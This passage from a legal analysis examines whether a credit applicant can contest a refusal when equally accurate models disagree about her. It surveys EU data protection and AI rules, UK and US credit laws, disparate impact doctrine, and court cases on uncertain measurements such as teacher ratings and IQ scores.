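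A company can no longer refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. To protect the secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. This helps Ana, because a vote share reveals so little of what the company wants to protect.

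The Court was less helpful about what counts as a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a national court could be satisfied if the agency told CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, can't establish that a refusal was wrong. Ana's lender could tell her that one more year of credit history would have got her the loan. She would learn something about the model, but not whether 0.54 was a good forecast. The explanation is meant to help her contest the refusal, yet she still wouldn't have a good argument against it.

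### Whether the explanation covers models the lender didn't use

Freiesleben and colleagues think European law arguably already entitles Ana to more. They read the right to an explanation as covering any evidence that helps a person understand how a decision about them was made. That should include how uncertain the decision was, as shown by the split among equally good models. They find support in Recital 71, since a decision-maker that must minimise errors should care whether a forecast could easily have gone the other way. Without evidence of uncertainty, they argue, the right to contest may become meaningless.

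The words "actually applied" cause them the most difficulty. The lender applied one model to Ana. The other 99 played no part in her refusal, and in most cases nobody has trained them. It is difficult to see how a description of the procedure actually applied could include the results of models the lender did not apply.

The CJEU wants people to understand the reasons that led to a decision, and the random seed and the resample helped lead to Ana's refusal. An extra year of credit history would have changed the result, but a lender that mentions the credit history and leaves out the role of chance in training has arguably given her a selective account of why she was refused. Bayamlıoğlu's reading of Article 22 supports the same conclusion, because a person can't challenge a forecast as unreliable without knowing anything about its reliability.

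How far this answer applies probably depends on what the lender did. If it scores every applicant with 100 models and averages the results, or sends cases where the models disagree to an officer, the disagreement is part of the procedure it applied, and the lender should have to explain it. If the lender trained 50 models and kept the best, a court could rule either way, because the lender chose the model before using any of Ana's data. If it trained only one model, Ana would be asking it to do new research. A right to an explanation of an existing decision is a weak basis for that request, however useful the research would be.

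Ana may have a simpler route if forecasts from rival models exist. In CK's case, the agency had apparently produced one credit assessment for the phone company and given CK a different one. The CJEU said that if the agency had withheld the real assessment, CK should get it through her ordinary right of access to her personal data, and the agency must explain how it reached that result. Similarly, if the lender ran 100 models on Ana and kept the results, all 100 forecasts should count as her personal data, and she should be able to request them without arguing about what "explanation" means.

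Unfortunately, this gives the lender a reason not to check refusals against rival models, because each check creates evidence that the applicant can demand. A regulator could correct the incentive by requiring the check.

Recital 71 is a better basis for such a requirement than for Ana's own request. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law and do not create rights independently of the articles, although the SCHUFA ruling shows that the Court takes this one seriously. The recital also describes a duty to use appropriate procedures and minimise errors, which doesn't extend to telling each person how much error remains. But the GDPR also requires the lender to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the principles on personal data, and data protection authorities can demand all the information they need. An authority could therefore ask for the vote shares even if Ana couldn't.

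The duty to minimise errors has some force here because model disagreement is often avoidable. Averaging the 100 models lowers the expected squared error by the variance of their forecasts. For Ana, this would save

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.35² ≈ 0.029

compared with drawing one of them at random. For Ben the saving is only 0.0006. A lender with a small model could make this improvement cheaply, and an authority might reasonably ask why it hadn't.

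It would not directly help Ana, because the averaged model refuses her too. This weakens the argument that disagreement between models justifies reversal under Recital 71, though not the argument that it justifies disclosure. At most, the recital supports an order to make the decision properly.

### Whether a forecast can be inaccurate data

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and people can have inaccurate data corrected. If 0.54 counts as inaccurate, Ana could ask the lender to correct it and decide again, so she wouldn't need the right to contest.

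Whether the 0.54 is accurate depends on what it is supposed to represent. If it is a record of what the deployed model produced, it is accurate. If it is a prediction of what Ana will do, it can't be straightforwardly right or wrong, because she will either repay or default and 0.54 is compatible with both. If it is an estimate of her true probability given her recorded features, it may be badly wrong, but she would have to show what the right number is.

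In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the CJEU held that a candidate's answers are personal data but that he couldn't use the right to rectification to correct the wrong ones afterwards. The Court judged accuracy by the data's purpose. Exam answers are meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, and wrong answers do that accurately. A lender could argue that 0.54 likewise accurately records the model's output. But it keeps the forecast to estimate whether someone will repay, and a forecast far from the truth serves that purpose poorly. So the case leaves room for Ana's argument, without making it easy to prove.

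European data protection authorities discussed a similar problem in their joint guidelines on automated decisions, which they revised in 2018 and which the CJEU drew on in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Under the guidelines, the right to rectification covers a person's score or profile as well as the facts behind it. The guidelines give the example of a surgery whose computer puts a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never gets the disease, because it only indicated a higher likelihood. The patient may still add a supplementary statement to the file, such as one based on a more advanced statistical model that uses more data.

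This is very close to Ana's situation. It would let her add a rival model's result to the lender's file as relevant information about her. But her rival model is only as good as the lender's, whereas the surgery's patient has a better one. Even that patient only gets a statement added to the file and does not get a new diagnosis.

Britain's data protection regulator separates the legal principle of accuracy from what its guidance on AI calls statistical accuracy, which is how often a system's answers are correct. An organisation's system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but not every inference has to be right. The organisation should also record inferences as informed guesses, not facts. For Ana, following that advice properly would mean recording "0.54, with equally good models ranging up to 0.89". Recording 0.54 alone would overstate the lender's precision. Correcting the record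 wouldn't by itself change the decision, but it would show a loan officer reading the file that the case was uncertain.

All 100 models underestimate Carla's chance of repaying, so she has a stronger claim of inaccuracy than Ana. If another lender's records showed that people with her recorded features repay 85 percent of the time, she would have evidence that her estimate was wrong and by how much. Ana's evidence shows only that at least one of 0.54 and 0.89 is wrong.

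In a 2019 article, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt found existing law too weak on this point and proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to inferences that could seriously affect someone and are hard to verify, such as forecasts used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, the organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why it is relevant to the decision, and show that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

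The demand for statistical reliability is the one that would help Ana, because it puts the burden on the lender and doesn't require her to know her true probability. But it would help only if the model had to be reliable for her in particular. A model that is right about 95 percent of applicants meets the usual standard, and the lender would cite that figure. Someone would have to specify that a method isn't reliable for a person when retraining it moves their forecast by 0.35. Courts and legislators have not adopted the proposal as a general right, so it remains an argument about what the law should be.

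### A right to a review of credit decisions

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, is more specific. Under Article 18, if a lender's assessment of an applicant involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express a view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant about the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

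Article 18 has two advantages over Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so it covers Ben even if a loan officer made the final decision. It also expressly provides for a review, so the applicant needn't argue about what "contest" means. But its scope is narrower in other respects. It generally covers consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros and excludes mortgages, so an applicant who wants to buy a house still has to rely on the GDPR.

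The lender must also explain the "logic and risks involved" in the automated processing. That wording gives Ana a slightly stronger argument than the GDPR does for being told about model disagreement. One risk of relying on a single trained model is that the result may depend on chance differences in training, as hers did. A lender might reply that "risks" means general risks, which it can describe in a standard paragraph. Even then, it would have to disclose that equally good models can disagree, so applicants would at least know what to ask about.

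However, the directive also makes reversal harder. To protect people from debts they can't pay, it allows lenders to grant credit only if their assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. In cases of doubt, the default is therefore refusal. A reviewer who can't decide between 0.54 and 0.89 has not confidently found that Ana is likely to repay, and could cite the directive as a reason to refuse her.

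The directive limits when lenders may lend but doesn't require them to lend to everyone who qualifies. If "likely" meant only "more likely than not", even a repayment probability of 0.54 would be enough, and the directive would permit lending to both Ana and Ben. A lender that needs a probability of 0.70 to break even could still refuse them.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to how dangerous their use is, and it lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

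Article 86, like the Consumer Credit Directive, covers decisions in which a person took part. Otherwise it adds little for Ana. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the CJEU has now found one in the GDPR. An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision also probably wouldn't cover what 99 unused models would have done. The article doesn't provide for a review or a reversal.

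The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has since changed the timetable. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the compromise delayed certain obligations for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Parliament approved the simplification measures in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the member states gave final approval the same month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

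Article 86 has arguably applied since August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that sets the requirements for high-risk systems. The opposing argument is that a right concerning high-risk systems can't take effect until the rules for classifying them apply. An applicant refused in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, which don't raise this problem.

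The delay matters more for the tool for reporting conflict ratios that Frohnapfel and colleagues want vendors to supply, because vendors have less reason to build it until they have to meet the Act's requirements.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a conditional permission. The Commission also wanted to make it easier for a lender to claim that automation is necessary for a contract. Data protection authorities currently read "necessary" narrowly, so a lender that could have used a loan officer may struggle to make that claim.

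Member states negotiating in the Council of the EU have shifted their position on Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early text that appeared to remove the proposed changes to the article's structure. In May 2026 a revised compromise, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the description of Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But the draft's recital also made clear that a lender may automate a decision that a human could have taken.

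One sentence in the drafting history seems to fit model multiplicity well. When several automated solutions are "equally effective", the controller, meaning the organisation responsible for the data, should use the less intrusive one. This rule ranks equally good models by how much they intrude on privacy. If one of Ana's models used her shopping history and another didn't, the lender would have to prefer the second, whichever of them would approve her. The rule gives no basis for choosing among 100 models that use exactly the same features and differ only in their seeds.

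The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own position. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that it had none on 25 October. Ana's refusal in December 2026 therefore falls under the original Article 22. Even the looser version would mostly affect whether the lender may automate the decision at all. Ana would lose her argument that the lender should have used a person from the start, but her position on what the disagreement proves would be about the same.

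### Britain after the 2025 Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate an ordinary credit decision. The tighter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

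In exchange, when the lender makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If Ana lived in Manchester, these safeguards would get her a review on much the same terms as in Munich, but she could no longer argue that the automated refusal was unlawful from the beginning. Like EU law, the Act leaves open what grounds count, what the person must prove and what happens if they succeed.

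Her claim to evidence is less certain in Britain. Courts there may take account of CJEU rulings made after 2020, including SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, but don't have to follow them. A British judge could decide that a credit agency doesn't make a "decision" when it calculates a score, or that the right to information about a decision entitles her to less than the explanation the CJEU requires. But if the lender ran rival models on her and kept the forecasts, those would still be her personal data, and her ordinary right of access to them would not depend on either ruling.

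Britain has an unusual route outside data protection law. A consumer can complain about a lender to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes without a court and decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. An ombudsman can award compensation and direct the firm to take whatever steps seem just and appropriate, including steps that a court could not order. In principle, those could include a fresh assessment, and perhaps even an offer of credit. Ana would still have to persuade the ombudsman that refusing her was unfair. The lender would have a good defence if it had examined the split, asked for her bank statements and explained why it remained unconvinced, but a much weaker one if it refused to say whether it had ever trained a second model.

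## What United States law lets a person contest

In most of the United States, Ana would have no general right to have a person reconsider her application. Federal law entitles her to the lender's reasons and lets her correct her credit record. Constitutional rights to a fair procedure bind public bodies, not private lenders. A few states go further, but none of the laws below makes disagreement among equally good models a ground for reversing a decision.

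| Law | Refusals it covers | Ground needed | Remedy | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any refusal of credit | None | Specific reasons | In force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Those that rest on a credit report | Wrong, incomplete or unverifiable data | Corrected record | In force |
| California regulations | Fully automated ones, but few consumer loans | None | Opt-out, or appeal to a person | Compliance by 1 January 2027 |
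| Colorado SB 26-189 | Those a model materially influenced | None for a review | Human review, if commercially reasonable | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| Minnesota privacy law | Those that rest on profiling, but few consumer loans | Wrong data, for a new decision | Reasons, and sometimes a new decision | 31 July 2025 |

### Reasons and corrections under federal law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. It also requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must name the main factors that counted against the applicant. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

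The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way for a lender to identify the reasons for a denial. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off, then reports the factors where the applicant falls furthest short. Suppose Ana gets 12 points for the length of her credit history, where those people average 30, and 22 points for her card balances, where they average 24. The lender would tell her that her credit history is too short.

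That may accurately describe the model that refused her. But one of the 40 models that favour her might give credit history much less weight, and two models that both refuse her might do so for different reasons. The lender doesn't have to mention any of this. Ana could argue that the random seed was one of the real reasons for her refusal, but the commentary ties reasons to the factors a lender considered or scored, and the seed isn't one of them.

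The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a refusal is based on a report from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used. Ana can then get a free copy of her report and dispute what is in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete any entry that is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify.

A dispute with the bureau would help Aisha, whose debt-to-income ratio was wrong, if the mistake came from the bureau's file, but not if the bank made it in its own calculations. The FCRA doesn't require a lender to decide again after the bureau corrects a record, so Aisha might have to reapply.

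Ana has nothing to correct, because all her entries are right and the 0.54 is the lender's own conclusion. If the lender had bought a score from the bureau, she could point to the bureau's duty to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". She would still have to show that the score was inaccurate, and the split among the models can't prove that on its own. The lender's notice would also give her the range of possible scores, but this is the scoring scale, such as 300 to 850, not the range of scores other models would have given her.

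### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on refusals made using complex models. Their main point, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, is that a lender can't excuse itself from ECOA's requirements because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In the second, the bureau warned lenders against ticking a reason on its sample form that didn't accurately describe why they had refused someone.

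Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day because, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau now prefers not to issue guidance. It did not question the documents' content or conclusions.

Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three major changes that the National Consumer Law Center lists all concern discrimination rules and special credit programmes, not notices of refusal. A lender that told Ana only that its neural network had turned her down would still be breaking the law, but she no longer has a clear official statement to cite.

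The circulars would not have helped her much with model disagreement. They required a lender to explain what its model did, however complicated the model was, and a lender could do that without training a second model.

### California's opt-out and appeal

New California rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026 under the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Businesses that already automate significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), significant decisions include granting or denying loans, housing, jobs, education and healthcare.

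The rules apply only when technology replaces a human decision-maker, or the business uses its output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency defended this narrow scope during the rulemaking, arguing that decisions without human involvement carry more risk. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, the rules would cover Ana, but they would not cover Ben if a loan officer really decided his case.

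A business must let people opt out of the automated decision unless an exception applies. The main exception is for a business that offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider whatever the person submits and may consider other information. If Ana somehow had the 100 forecasts and submitted them, the reviewer would have to consider them. The rules don't require evidence of error before an appeal, and they don't specify what evidence should lead the reviewer to reverse the decision.

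The business chooses which of these routes to offer. If someone opts out after being refused, the business has 15 business days to stop processing their data with the technology, but the refusal stands. Ana would have to apply again and have a person assess her, whereas an appeal would at least reopen the original decision.

She could also ask how the technology worked in her case. The business must explain the technology's logic well enough for her to understand how it turned her data into an output, though the business may withhold trade secrets. It may also disclose the range of possible outputs, but the regulations describe this as a way for her to compare herself with other consumers. They don't require the business to report what an equally good model would have produced.

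All this is of limited use to borrowers, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. The Act covers most of what someone puts on an application for a personal loan. The law firm Wyrick Robbins points out that the new rules therefore don't apply to lending decisions based on such information. But Fox Rothschild (2020) reports that, according to the state's attorney general, the exemption applies to the information and not to the institution, so a bank that automates its hiring still has to comply with the rules.

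An employer doesn't have to offer job applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess their ability to do the job, and the technology "works for the business's purpose" and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer would probably say that a model with good average accuracy works for its purpose, even if retraining the model would change the result for a particular candidate. Someone refused a flat by an automated system would be more likely to be offered an appeal.

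### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law covers only decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law's start.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending decisions even if they are not fully automated, as long as a system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. This includes the decision about Ben, who went to a loan officer because of his forecast of 0.66.

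Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe in plain language what part the system played and explain how to ask for more information. An applicant can request the system's name and version number, which would help Ana establish which model refused her. A lender can combine this information with its federal notice if the combined notice meets both sets of requirements.

The applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider available and relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. An officer could therefore still refuse Ana on the evidence. But if the officer read her file, couldn't decide between 0.54 and 0.89, and refused her because the model's output was a refusal, that would not be a proper review.

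The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's "material limitations". This requirement is probably the closest any of these American laws comes to addressing model uncertainty. If retraining a model moves someone's forecast by 0.35, that shift is surely a limitation of the forecast, and a material one when it decides the case. But the information is for the reviewer, and the law doesn't clearly entitle Ana to see it. Vendors must tell lenders about a system's known limitations, so a vendor that has never compared its model with others may have nothing to report.

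A lender has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a qualification that the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, omits. A lender might say that a small loan doesn't justify an hour of an officer's time. On the earlier figures, though, finding out which models were right was worth up to 0.76 to Ana's lender, and an officer's hour cost 0.30. It's hard to call a review commercially unreasonable if it is worth more than it costs, but the lender would have to know about the models' disagreement to work this out.

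The right to correct data is narrower than in Europe. Applicants can correct inaccurate personal data, but the law expressly does not require lenders to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Ana therefore couldn't use this right to replace the 0.54. Carla couldn't either, even with strong evidence that people like her repay 85 percent of the time. She would do better to give that evidence to the human reviewer.

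If the lender ignored either of them, they couldn't sue it under this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the lender 60 days to correct the violation. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must also adopt rules on notices and reviews by 1 January 2027, and could use them to explain what counts as a material limitation.

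### Questioning a result in Minnesota

An unusual right in Minnesota's privacy law took effect on 31 July 2025. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, someone affected by a significant decision that used profiling can "question the result" and learn why the profiling led to that decision. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. If feasible, the organisation must also tell the person what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future.

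According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (2025), the law's sponsor called this provision one of the law's unique features and had decisions about jobs, housing and education in mind. The law doesn't cover most consumer lending because it exempts banks, credit unions and data that lenders handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

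For people the law does cover, the strength of this right depends on what "question" means. A template letter from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the sender wants to "contest and request review of the outcome". But the statute requires a new evaluation, using corrected data, only if the decision used inaccurate personal data. Someone in Aisha's position at a company the law covers would have a stronger right than under the FCRA, since the company would have to decide again. Someone in Ana's position could demand an explanation, but the company wouldn't have to reconsider.

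It is harder to argue here than in Europe that an unreliable forecast is itself inaccurate data, because under the statute data are an input to the profiling, and the organisation must repeat the profiling after correcting them. Running the same model on Ana's unchanged data would give 0.54 again.

The organisation has 45 days to respond to a request, with one possible extension of another 45, and must provide an internal appeal if it declines to act. If the appeal fails, the organisation must tell the person how to complain to the attorney general. Individuals can't sue, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes, so the attorney general decides whether to pursue a complaint.

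### Where an equally good model already counts

The existence of an equally good model can decide a case in one part of American law, the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and test scores for certain jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company couldn't show that either was related to job performance.

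A case normally goes through three steps:

1. The people challenging the practice show that it disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The organisation defends it as a business necessity, meaning that it serves a legitimate need.
3. The challengers can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well.

A scoring model usually gets through the second step, because predicting repayment is a legitimate need and the lender can show that its model does this. The third step is where model multiplicity matters. Suppose a lender's model and a rival are equally profitable and equally accurate, but differ as follows:

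| | Deployed model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of 1,000 Black applicants | 420 | 500 |
| Approved, of 1,000 white applicants | 600 | 590 |
| Black approval rate divided by white rate | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The lender could narrow the gap by using a different model that serves it equally well, so it can't say that the whole gap was necessary.

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke, Kim, Barocas and Hsu (2024) argue that such alternatives almost always exist, but that developers are unlikely to find them without looking. Challengers usually have to produce the alternative, which is difficult without the lender's data and code. Black et al. therefore want the lender to show, as part of its defence at the second step, that it made a reasonable search before deploying the model. This seems fair, since a lender that has never looked for an alternative has little basis for calling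 its model necessary.

A search through many models can turn up one that looks better only by chance. In the example, the two models disagree about 180 Black applicants, of whom 130 gain from the rival and 50 lose. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13, so a difference of 80 is very unlikely to be luck. If the rival had approved only 10 more people and was the best of 100 candidates, its advantage could easily disappear with the next 1,000 applicants. Both sides should test a proposed alternative on people whose records were not used to choose it.

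A rival model carries weight here, though it carries little in Ana's own complaint, mainly because the group's claim doesn't depend on which model is right about anyone. The group claims that the lender could have avoided some of the harm, and a rival that performs as well with a smaller gap is direct evidence of that. The lender can also satisfy the claim without approving everyone, because switching to the rival narrows the gap for the group as a whole.

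### What federal agencies have done to the doctrine

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining the national banks it supervises for disparate impact. A CFPB final rule, in force since 21 July 2026, removes the doctrine from Regulation B, which governs credit. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will no longer use disparate impact under ECOA.

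The bureau relies partly on ECOA's wording, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. It concluded that this phrase doesn't refer to an action's effects (KPMG, 2026). According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, the bureau also notes that the Supreme Court has never held that disparate impact claims are available under every anti-discrimination law. The opposing argument draws on ECOA's history. Regulation B's commentary had long cited congressional reports that endorsed an effects test for credit, modelled on the one in employment law.

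Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Since 2024, federal courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, so an applicant can still sue and ask a judge to reject that reading. But ECOA protects lenders that act in good faith on the bureau's official rules, even if a court later strikes those rules down, so an applicant might persuade the judge and still recover nothing.

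Mortgage applicants are in a better position. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, allows disparate impact claims, and the CFPB can't change that by amending Regulation B. State discrimination laws also still apply. Under Colorado's new law, both the vendor and the user of a system may be liable under those discrimination laws, with fault divided between the two. But DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the state has dropped the 2024 law's separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That duty could have given lenders a reason to search for better models before anyone complained.

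### Why the group's claim doesn't get Ana a loan

Suppose Ana is one of the 580 Black applicants whom the deployed model refused in the example. The challengers win, and the lender switches to the rival model, which approves 130 of those 580 people, or about 22 percent, and refuses the other 450. It also refuses 50 Black applicants whom the first model had approved. Ana has helped to prove that the lender refused too many Black applicants, without proving that it should have approved her.

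Even if Ana is among the 130, the lender might not have to adopt that particular rival model. Another could be just as profitable, narrow the gap by just as much and still refuse her. The law calls for a less discriminatory way of choosing borrowers. Kim argues that a white applicant has no claim to the old model, and by the same reasoning Ana has no claim to a particular new one.

Disparate impact doctrine also doesn't help her if the disagreement among the models is unrelated to a protected group. Her lender's 100 models could split 40 to 60 over her application while approving the same share of Black and white applicants, or of women and men. She would then have no disparate impact claim, despite having the same evidence that her own forecast is uncertain.

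ECOA lets an individual applicant sue for actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But to recover the cost of losing the loan, Ana would have to show that she would have got it if the lender had not discriminated. Courts have faced a similar difficulty in employment cases with more victims than jobs. They have sometimes divided the lost pay among everyone who might have been hired, because they could not tell who would have been.

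## When courts have set decisions aside because a measurement was uncertain

Courts have dealt with other unreliable measurements of people, including teacher ratings, IQ tests, DNA software and prison risk scores. In each of the five cases below, the person who challenged the measurement won something in court, though usually less than they wanted. No court ruled for them on the ground that equally good models disagreed.

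### A teacher's rating that fell from 14 to 1

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, New York, since 1997. For the 2012–13 school year, the state gave her 14 points out of 20 for her pupils' growth in test scores, which counted as "Effective". The next year it gave her 1 point, or "Ineffective", although her new class had done about as well as the old one. In the first year, 68.75 percent of her pupils met the state standard in both English and maths. In the second, 61.1 percent met it in English and 72.2 percent in maths, about twice the state average. In the third year, her rating was "Effective" again.

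The state's model compared each pupil's result with those of pupils who had similar earlier scores. Very good pupils had little room to improve. One of Lederman's pupils answered 64 questions correctly and 2 incorrectly, but the model had predicted a higher score, so Lederman got 27 out of 100 for that pupil's growth.

Small classes also make an average unstable, and her rating was based on 32 pupils. If pupils' growth ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average of 32 of them will typically be off by about 29/√32, or 5 points, by chance.

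The state had a reasonable reply. Its expert said that 26 of the 32 pupils had done worse than similar pupils elsewhere. He also looked at the 100 teachers whose classes most resembled hers, and 85 had received one of the two highest ratings, so the model didn't give low ratings to everyone with a strong class.

The New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, decided *Lederman v. King* in May 2016. Lederman had to show that the rating lacked a "sound basis in reason or regard to the facts", and Justice Roger McDonough ruled that she had done so. He relied on evidence that the model was biased against teachers of very strong or very weak pupils, on the size and make-up of her class, and on the "wholly unexplained swing" in her score from 14 to 1. He found it most telling that the state graded on a curve, which rated 7 percent of teachers "Ineffective" every year however well their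 pupils did.

The swing in Lederman's score most resembles Ana's case, since Ana's forecast moves from 0.89 to 0.54 when nothing about her has changed. We can't tell whether the court would have set the score aside for the swing without the curve and the bias. Lederman might have had a bad year, but the state never showed what had gone wrong, and McDonough called that failure critical.

The judge set aside the score and the rating but did not replace them. He declined to rule on the model because the state had already suspended its use and promised a new one. Education Week (2016) reported that this was apparently the first time a court had sided with a teacher in a dispute over such methods, but that the ruling was unlikely to have a wide effect.

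### An IQ score of 71

McDonough had no agreed figure for how far a teacher's rating might be off. IQ tests come with one, the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a person's score on one occasion and the average they would get over many. Test designers calculate it as

standard error of measurement = spread of scores in the population × √(1 − reliability)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. IQ scores have a spread (a standard deviation) of 15 points, so a test with a reliability of 0.972 has a standard error of about 2.5. A score of 71 then means a true score between 68.5 and 73.5 with 68 percent confidence, and between 66 and 76 with 95 percent confidence.

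Courts used those figures to decide whether Florida could execute Freddie Lee Hall for a murder he committed in 1978. The US Constitution forbids the execution of people with intellectual disability. Florida required a prisoner to produce an IQ score of 70 or below before its courts would consider any other evidence of disability. Hall's admissible scores ran from 71 to 80, so the courts disregarded the evidence from his teachers, doctors and family.

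In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four. Florida relied on a scientific measurement but ignored the error that the test's designers report. The Court held that when a score falls within the margin of error, the prisoner must be able to present other evidence, such as how well he copes with daily life. Hall's lawyers did not object to states that use a strict cutoff of 75, which is 70 plus two standard errors.

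The ruling gave Hall only a hearing. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that Hall "may or may not be intellectually disabled". In 2016, Florida's supreme court found that he was disabled and replaced his death sentence with life imprisonment.

A lender that followed the same principle would refuse people automatically only if the top of their range was below its threshold. Ben's range reaches 0.71 and Ana's reaches 0.89, so both could submit more evidence. Adding a fixed margin to the threshold is simpler, and it works for IQ because the error is about the same for everyone who scores near 70. It wouldn't work for the lender because, like the cut-off bands that some banks use, it would include Ben but miss Ana.

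The opinion also warns that several similar scores don't prove that the score is right, because the test may be flawed or examiners may give it in a consistently flawed way. This warning applies to Carla, whom all 100 models underestimate.

Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the Constitution left the choice of method to the states. Florida already let prisoners take more than one test, and he saw no national agreement that a state must also allow for the standard error. By his count, 12 death-penalty states allowed for it, 10 did not, and 9 had taken no clear position.

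### Five scores for one man

When a person has taken several tests, a court has to decide how to interpret the scores together. Joseph Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had taken five IQ tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama law required him to show that his IQ was more likely than not 70 or below. A federal trial judge called it a "close case", then considered how Smith managed in daily life and found him intellectually disabled, and an appeals court agreed.

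In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back because it couldn't tell what the appeals court had meant. One possible reading was that a prisoner meets the IQ requirement whenever the range around his lowest score extends down to 70.

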